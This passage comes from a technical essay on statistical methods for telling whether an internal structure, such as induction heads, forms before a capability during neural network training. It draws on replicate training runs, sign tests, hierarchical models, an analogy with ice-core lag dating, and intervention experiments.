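x(t + 1) = 0.5 x(t) + c · y(t) + noise

With a measurement at every step, the influence of y on the next x has strength c. If the researcher keeps only every k-th step, the coefficient becomes c · k · 0.5^(k − 1). At k = 10 this is about 0.02c, so the lead almost vanishes. The two variables are still correlated at the same checkpoint, because the events that link them happened between the saved steps. They therefore appear to change together even though y leads x.

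In this example, the test wouldn't give the opposite direction, because the current value of y contains everything useful for predicting its future. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) derives a similar result for two continuous processes with a delay between them. When their noise is uncorrelated, the measured influence is zero in the false direction at any sampling interval, but varies with the interval in the true direction.

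That protection is unlikely to hold for training curves. While a marker is rising, its next value depends on its recent direction as well as its current level. Suppose y behaves like this and x reflects what y was one step earlier. At a saved checkpoint, x then carries information about a value of y that was never recorded. This information helps predict y, so the test indicates that behavior Granger-causes structure even though the influence runs only from structure to behavior. Measurement noise in y has the same effect, because x then contains extra information about the true value of y. The noise from using a small test set for one marker could therefore change the apparent direction of influence.

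The tests also need many rises and falls, but an ability and its structure usually arise only once in a run. With 20 checkpoints and two past values of each marker, a test has 18 usable observations to estimate five coefficients, and perhaps three of them fall during the rise.

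## Repeating the measurement over training runs

Each marker usually rises once in a training run, so a run gives one lag between them, however many checkpoints and test questions the researcher uses. Getting another lag requires another run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tested ten Pythia runs per model size on repeating a string. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned it, but at different steps.

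### What counts as a replicate

The claim that a structure forms before an ability partly applies to future training runs. Using more test questions and checkpoints gives a more precise estimate of the lag between the two in one run, but it doesn't show how much the lag will differ in the next.

Suppose a researcher measures the lags of 20 abilities in one run. Lags have a standard deviation of 200 steps within a run, and the average lags of different runs have a standard deviation of 300 steps. Based only on the variation among abilities, the standard error of the average lag is 200/√20, or about 45 steps. As an estimate for training in general, the average has a standard error of √(300² + 45²), or about 303 steps. Measuring 400 abilities in the same run would only lower this to about 300, while measuring 20 abilities in each of five runs would lower it to about 136. Using the 45-step error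 for training in general would treat the abilities as replicates, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication.

Test items from one run are linked in the same way, so they are not separate observations. In the Pythia runs, different prompts for the same copying task became solvable at different steps. But the same study identified the attention heads behind each prompt in seven of the 410-million-parameter runs, and the overlap between prompts averaged nearly five times what chance would give, so when those heads form late in a run, many prompts become solvable late.

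### Counting the orders

The simplest analysis is a sign test, which takes one lag from each run and counts how many are positive. If both orders were equally likely, n runs would all agree, in either direction, with probability 2 × 0.5ⁿ.

| Runs | Two-sided p if all agree | Two-sided p if one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
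| 9 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

If all runs show the same order, it takes at least six to reach the usual 5% significance level. If one run disagrees, it takes nine, including that one. The structural change came first in all three of Chen and colleagues' BERT runs, but three runs would agree by chance a quarter of the time, so most of the support for that order has to come from the measurements within each run.

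A t test also uses the sizes of the lags, so it can give stronger evidence from few runs. Lags of 150, 180, 200, 220 and 250 steps give a p-value of about 0.0003, compared with 0.0625 from the sign test. But the t test assumes that lags are roughly normally distributed across runs, and five runs are too few to check this.

The standard sign test drops ties. This keeps the test valid because, if neither order is favored, a tie is equally likely to hide either one. Suppose the structure changes first in four runs out of ten and the other six are ties. Dropping the ties leaves four runs, all with the structure first, and a p-value of 0.125. If the structure actually changed first in all six ties, the p-value would be 0.002, and if the behavior did, most runs would have the behavior first. The researcher should therefore report the number of runs with the structure first, with the behavior first,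 and tied. The average lag should include the ties, because most of them come from short lags and omitting them makes the typical lag look longer than it is.

More runs don't always show which change came first. Suppose the structure forms near step 1,100 and the behavior near step 1,300 with every seed. If every run has checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, both changes first appear at the step 2,000 checkpoint, however many runs there are. Saving the checkpoints at different steps in different runs solves this. Most runs still record a lag of zero and the rest record a lag of 1,000 steps, but the average over 30 runs is about 200 steps, with a standard error of 73.

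Some runs have no behavioral onset, and leaving them out biases the dates. Dong reran three sets of small networks with twice the training budget and found that the median date among runs that had formed the circuit within the original budget was 15% to 19% too early. Counting the unfinished runs as later than all the others gave medians that matched the longer runs exactly. A run in which the structure formed but the ability never appeared gives a lower bound on the lag. A run in which neither appeared gives no information about their order, though readers should know how many such runs there were.

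### Averaging the curves first

Papers often plot the mean curve over seeds with a shaded band, but averaging can make a sudden change look gradual and its onset look too early. Suppose ten runs each follow a logistic rise with a width of 50 steps, and the midpoints are at steps 5,600, 5,700 and so on up to 6,500. Each run goes from 10% to 90% in about 220 steps, but the average of the ten curves takes about 810. The average curve reaches 10% at about step 5,644, while the individual runs reach it at step 5,940 on average.

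Averaging also discards the information about which structural and behavioral curves came from the same run. If the behavioral marker follows the structural one by 50 steps in each of these runs, the two average curves are 50 steps apart. Randomly shuffling the behavioral curves among the runs leaves both averages unchanged, but the behavioral marker now comes first in about 45% of the runs. The averaged plot is therefore the same whether the structural change always comes first or has no relation to the behavior.

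If three of ten runs never learn the task, the average accuracy levels off at 70% of its usual height and never reaches an 80% threshold, so it gives no onset even though seven runs passed the threshold. The remedy is to find the onset in each run and then average the onsets. To show the shape of the change, a researcher can align each run's curves at the structural onset before averaging them. Only real variation in the lag between the structural and behavioral onsets will then blur the behavioral curve.

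### Thirty runs of one configuration

The most thorough measurement of this kind is in Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds. The training data was an invented language in which each token depends on the one before and some passages repeat. Howe varied the distance between repeats because an early version of the language let the networks copy by position without forming induction heads.

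The structural marker was a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token, and its onset was when that score first reached 0.10. The behavioral marker was the copy advantage on repeated random sequences, measured in nats. Its onset was the first of two consecutive evaluations at 2 nats or more.

The structural change came before the behavioral change in all 30 runs. The behavioral onsets ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400, but the lags ranged only from 825 to 1,125 steps, with a median of 975. Without pairing the onsets by run, the structural and behavioral ranges would have overlapped, because the slowest run formed its previous-token head at step 6,275 or later, after the fastest run could already copy.

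The rank correlation between the two onsets was 0.977, with a 95% interval from 0.911 to 0.995. Howe also tried a rule based only on training loss, choosing the threshold in hindsight to give the rule its best chance. Its rank correlation with the behavioral onset was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it triggered 25 steps after the behavioral onset, so it was detecting the change while it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by correlation alone and reports that this plan failed.

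Adding 5,000 steps to every date of one marker leaves the correlation unchanged, so a correlation between dates can't show which marker comes first or by how much. It shows that runs where the structure appears early also tend to show the behavior early. A marker can also reliably come before another without their dates being correlated. In Howe's runs, copying improved slightly well before the main jump, but the timings of the early improvement and the jump had a correlation of −0.03. A forecast needs both a reliable lead and a correlation.

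Howe used the lag to forecast the behavioral onset at 975 steps after the previous-token head appeared, with margins set from the errors in 15 of the runs. The resulting 300-step interval contained the onset in all of the other 15. The same rule, fixed in advance, then succeeded in 10 of 10 runs of a wider network with fewer repeats and in 9 of 10 runs on a different invented language. These are good results, though 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 82%.

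Howe first defined the behavioral onset as the point where a run reached half of its maximum. One public model had an outlying score late in training, which raised the maximum and so moved the onset, and Howe switched to fixed thresholds everywhere. If a copy advantage levels off at 10 nats and a single late checkpoint scores 25, half of the maximum is 12.5, which only the outlier reaches, so the first definition places the onset there. Taking the median of several late checkpoints as the upper level would also have removed the problem.

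### A lag that scales with the run

The lag stayed at 975 steps through two changes of setting, so Howe tried to find out what determined it. Halving the learning rate made the lag 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so the lag was not a fixed number of steps. Over 80 runs with various settings, the structural onset came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the behavioral onset, with half of the runs between 82.5% and 86.5%.

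The original 30 runs could not have revealed this. If the structure always came at 0.843 of the way, the lag would be about 890 steps in the fastest run and 1,160 in the slowest. That difference of roughly 275 steps is close to the spread Howe observed around the supposedly fixed value. Distinguishing a constant lag from a proportional one requires runs that differ a lot in pace. Where a proportional lag is plausible, the researcher should analyze the logarithm of the ratio between the two onsets, with one value per run.

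Howe found the ratio after seeing the data, then tested it on five new runs with another learning rate. Their ratios, from 1.160 to 1.226, all fell inside the predicted range. But that range, 1.11 to 1.36, was almost exactly the full spread of the earlier 80 runs. If the structure forms at step 5,000, the range implies that the ability will appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800, an interval four times as wide as the earlier one. The 80 runs also mix two structural markers, because one of the languages needed a different signal.

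Dong also reports a proportional lag, with a ratio of about 1.24 between the induction head and the previous-token head. This ratio doesn't measure the same quantity as Howe's number, because Dong compares two attention scores at a threshold of 0.5, while Howe compares an attention score of 0.10 with a behavior. Dong offers a reason for the proportional pattern. Among small networks trained from scratch, seeds that took longer over one stage of learning also took longer over the next, with a correlation of 0.89. If each run has its own pace, a slower run would reach every stage proportionally later.

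### Runs in which the ability cannot form

If every run acquires the ability, the runs can show that the structure forms first, but not how often it forms without the ability following. Howe therefore trained networks that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repeats, and five had only one layer. In the ten trained without repeats, the previous-token score never passed 0.061, so the rule gave no false positives, although Howe had expected a previous-token head to form anyway.

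Howe then built a language in which attending to the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, even when nothing repeats. In ten runs without repeats, the previous-token head formed every time, between steps 650 and 4,400, but the ability never appeared. In this language, the head alone is therefore not a useful warning of the ability, even though it forms first wherever both appear.

Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation removed all ten false alarms. In the ten runs of this language that could learn induction, the combined signal ranked the behavioral onsets in the correct order and came a median of 1,900 steps before them. Across all the languages, the signal suited to each language produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. Howe calls the false-alarm rates certified, which is a little strong, because 33 runs without an alarm are compatible with a true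 rate of up to about 9%.

### Why public models give few replicates

Howe also found that five public Pythia suites, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, all gained induction at the same point, about 2.1 billion tokens. One checkpoint earlier, after 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019 and the copy advantage was 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93 and the copy advantage was 9.7 nats.

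Howe attributes the shared date to shared settings. Aoyama and colleagues give some support for this, since they found that batch size and context length, which are the same across the five suites, predicted when induction heads form, while model size made no significant difference. But the checkpoint spacing would produce the same agreement by itself, because any onset between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens is dated to 2.1 billion. The behavioral onsets in Howe's 30 runs spanned a factor of 1.31, and checkpoints that double in token count from a random starting point would put all 30 onsets in one gap about 61% of the time.

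*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* includes ten runs per Pythia size, so Howe's statement that public suites have only one run per configuration no longer holds for Pythia. Those runs could show whether the order of the changes is the same across seeds, but for induction their shared checkpoints would probably produce mostly ties.

Shared settings also reduce the number of independent replicates in a collection of public models. With two generations of OLMo added, Howe reports that the previous-token head leads in seven suites from three families. Seven independent cases would give a p-value of 0.016, but counting the five Pythia suites as one case and the OLMo generations as two leaves three cases and a p-value of 0.25. The appropriate p-value lies between these, and the 30 controlled runs are much better evidence for the order than the public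 models are.

Those 30 runs also have limits, most of which Howe states. They cover one ability, in two-layer networks, on invented languages. Researchers already knew of a structural precursor to this ability, which they don't for most abilities that anyone would want a warning of.

### Pooling uncertain lags

So far each run has contributed a single number, but runs can differ in how precisely they date their changes. A hierarchical model handles this with one equation for the variation between runs and another for the uncertainty within each:

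δᵣ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

ℓᵣ ~ Normal(δᵣ, sᵣ²)

Here ℓᵣ is the measured lag in run r, sᵣ is its standard error, and δᵣ is the true lag. The true lags vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ. When the uncertainty comes from checkpoint brackets, the bracket likelihood replaces the second line.

Suppose five runs have lags of 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 steps, each with a standard error of 100. If the researcher assumes that all runs share one true lag, the estimate is 500 steps with a standard error of 45. But the lags have a standard deviation of 316 steps, far more than the 100 expected from measurement error alone. The standard deviation of the true lags across runs, τ, is therefore about 300 steps, and the standard error of the mean is 141. A sixth run's true lag would have roughly a two-thirds chance of falling within about 330 steps of 500. Five runs are too few to estimate τ precisely,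 so a careful analysis would give a wider range.

Climate scientists have disputed this same choice. During the last ice age, Greenland warmed abruptly more than twenty times. Each of these warmings, called Dansgaard–Oeschger events, corresponds to a training run. The ice preserves several markers of each event: calcium from dust, which reflects wind patterns; sodium from sea salt, which reflects sea ice; oxygen isotopes, which reflect temperature; and the thickness of the yearly layers, which reflects snowfall. Erhardt and colleagues concluded in 2019 that sodium and the isotopes began to change about a decade after calcium and layer thickness. Riechers and Boers (2021) reanalyzed the same records in *Significance of uncertain phasing between the onsets of stadial–interstadial transitions*.

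Both studies date each change by fitting a ramp, which is three joined straight lines with the outer two flat. The onset t₀ is the point where the first line meets the second. The model also includes noise in which each deviation partly carries over into the next. The fit gives a probability distribution for t₀ instead of a single date, and subtracting the distributions for two markers gives a distribution for the lag between them in that event. For a single event, this distribution is several decades wide. Each pair of markers had 16 or 20 usable events.

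Erhardt and colleagues multiplied the distributions from all the events. This gives a narrow distribution for the lag, but it is correct only if every event had the same lag. Riechers and Boers let the lag vary from event to event and asked whether its mean could be zero or of the opposite sign. They drew a possible lag for each event from its distribution, applied three tests (a t test, a signed-rank test and a bootstrap test), and repeated this 6,000 times. When they used only each event's average lag, every test on every pair of markers gave a p-value between 0.01 and 0.04. When they included the uncertainty in each lag, the average p-values were between 0.07 and 0.23, and the share of draws with a significant result was between 24% and 61%.

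They conclude that the records don't establish a systematic order. They add that this isn't evidence against one, because a real lag of a decade could easily go undetected with so few events and such uncertain dates. In the terms used for training runs, the order is unresolved.

Riechers and Boers's procedure is probably too strict. Each event's average lag contains its own dating error, so the averages already scatter more than the true lags do, and an ordinary t test accounts for that extra scatter. Drawing a new value for every event adds the dating error a second time. A hierarchical model counts it only once, and they suggest such models as a next step.

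Dating errors don't cancel over many events, so an ordinary test on the average lags is unsound. *Estimating biases during detection of leads and lags between climate elements* (Slattery, Sime and colleagues, 2024) applied the ramp method to artificial records with known onsets. The method tended to date the onset too early, by up to 15 years, and the size of the error depended on the noise and on any slope before or after the jump. The markers differ in both, so their errors also differ, which produces a false lag. In a climate model, precipitation seemed to change 18 years before temperature, but correcting for the bias reduced this to about 10 years, with a p-value of 0.078. After the same correction, the lags in the ice core were consistent with zero.

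Finer sampling didn't change the bias, and neither would more events or more training runs. In the earlier example, exact match on five-token answers delayed the behavioral onset by 191 steps, and it would do so with every seed. Even if the true lag were zero, the structural change would appear to come first in all 30 of 30 runs, with a p-value of about 2 in a billion. Replication measures the variation between runs but can't detect an error that every run shares, so a researcher should test the whole dating procedure on simulated curves before training more networks.

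### Moving one change to see whether the other follows

Even a consistent lag over many runs does not show whether the structure produces the ability. To test this, a researcher can change training so that the structure forms at a different time. The earliest example is the "smeared key" experiment by Olsson and colleagues, which followed up their finding that induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same window of training.

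In an attention head, every token offers a vector called a key, and the head attends to the tokens whose keys match what the current token is looking for. To continue "Ada" with "Lovelace", the head must pick out the earlier "Lovelace" because "Ada" came before it. The key of "Lovelace" normally holds no information about "Ada" unless a head in an earlier layer has copied it there. Olsson and colleagues changed the key of each token j to a mixture:

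new key(j) = σ(α) · key(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · key(j − 1)

The function σ turns α into a number between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own α during training. The key of "Lovelace" can now include the key of "Ada", so a single head is enough.

If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer networks should now acquire it, and deeper networks might acquire it sooner. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer networks showed the sharp improvement they otherwise lack, and networks with two or more layers showed it earlier than usual.

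The one-layer result also weakens the rival explanation that both changes come from a general ability to combine heads in different layers, which a one-layer network cannot do. The result for deeper networks is less decisive because the modification gives every head access to the previous token, which could also speed up other mechanisms that use pairs of tokens. The comparison also uses only one run of each model, and the seed alone would cause some difference in timing. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where in-context learning may have other sources or its mechanism may change later in training.

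How to interpret an intervention depends on what else it changes. When Howe halved the learning rate, the previous-token head and copying both appeared later, and the ratio between their times stayed roughly the same. That is no evidence that one causes the other, because a lower learning rate delays nearly everything. Changing the training data has a similar weakness. Dong could induce copying at a chosen step by raising the share of repeated passages. This worked in all 10 runs above a certain share and in none of the 12 below it. Repeated passages reward every part of the circuit as well as the behavior, so the circuit and the behavior would change together even if neither depended on the other.

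Setting the structure directly is more informative. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* trained small transformers to compute, for each of 16 output bits, whether a fixed selection of eight input bits contained an odd number of ones. After 10,000 steps, they had made almost no progress. Adding a bias that steered attention to the right bits made training converge in under 1,000 steps, so the difficulty was clearly in finding the attention pattern. However, the right pattern for this task is known, and finding it is nearly the whole problem, which is true of few language model abilities.

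An intervention can also separate two changes that had always occurred together. In a set of grokking runs, the overall size of the weights predicted well when the network would generalize. Howe applied the same forecast to runs in which an intervention held the weights at a size where networks without the intervention never generalized. The networks with held weights generalized anyway, and the forecast's median lead fell to zero. Generalization therefore did not require the weight size that had accompanied it in ordinary runs.

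A good design is to train each seed twice, with and without the intervention, and record how far each onset moves. If the structure forms 400 steps earlier and so does the ability, the lag is preserved, and the missing structure was probably what delayed the ability. If the ability moves by only 100 steps, something else was delaying it for most of those 400 steps, although the structure may still be necessary. Repeating the comparison at several strengths of the intervention shows whether the two shifts stay in proportion. The researcher should also track a third marker with no plausible link to either change. If its onset moves by 400 steps too, the intervention has only made training faster.
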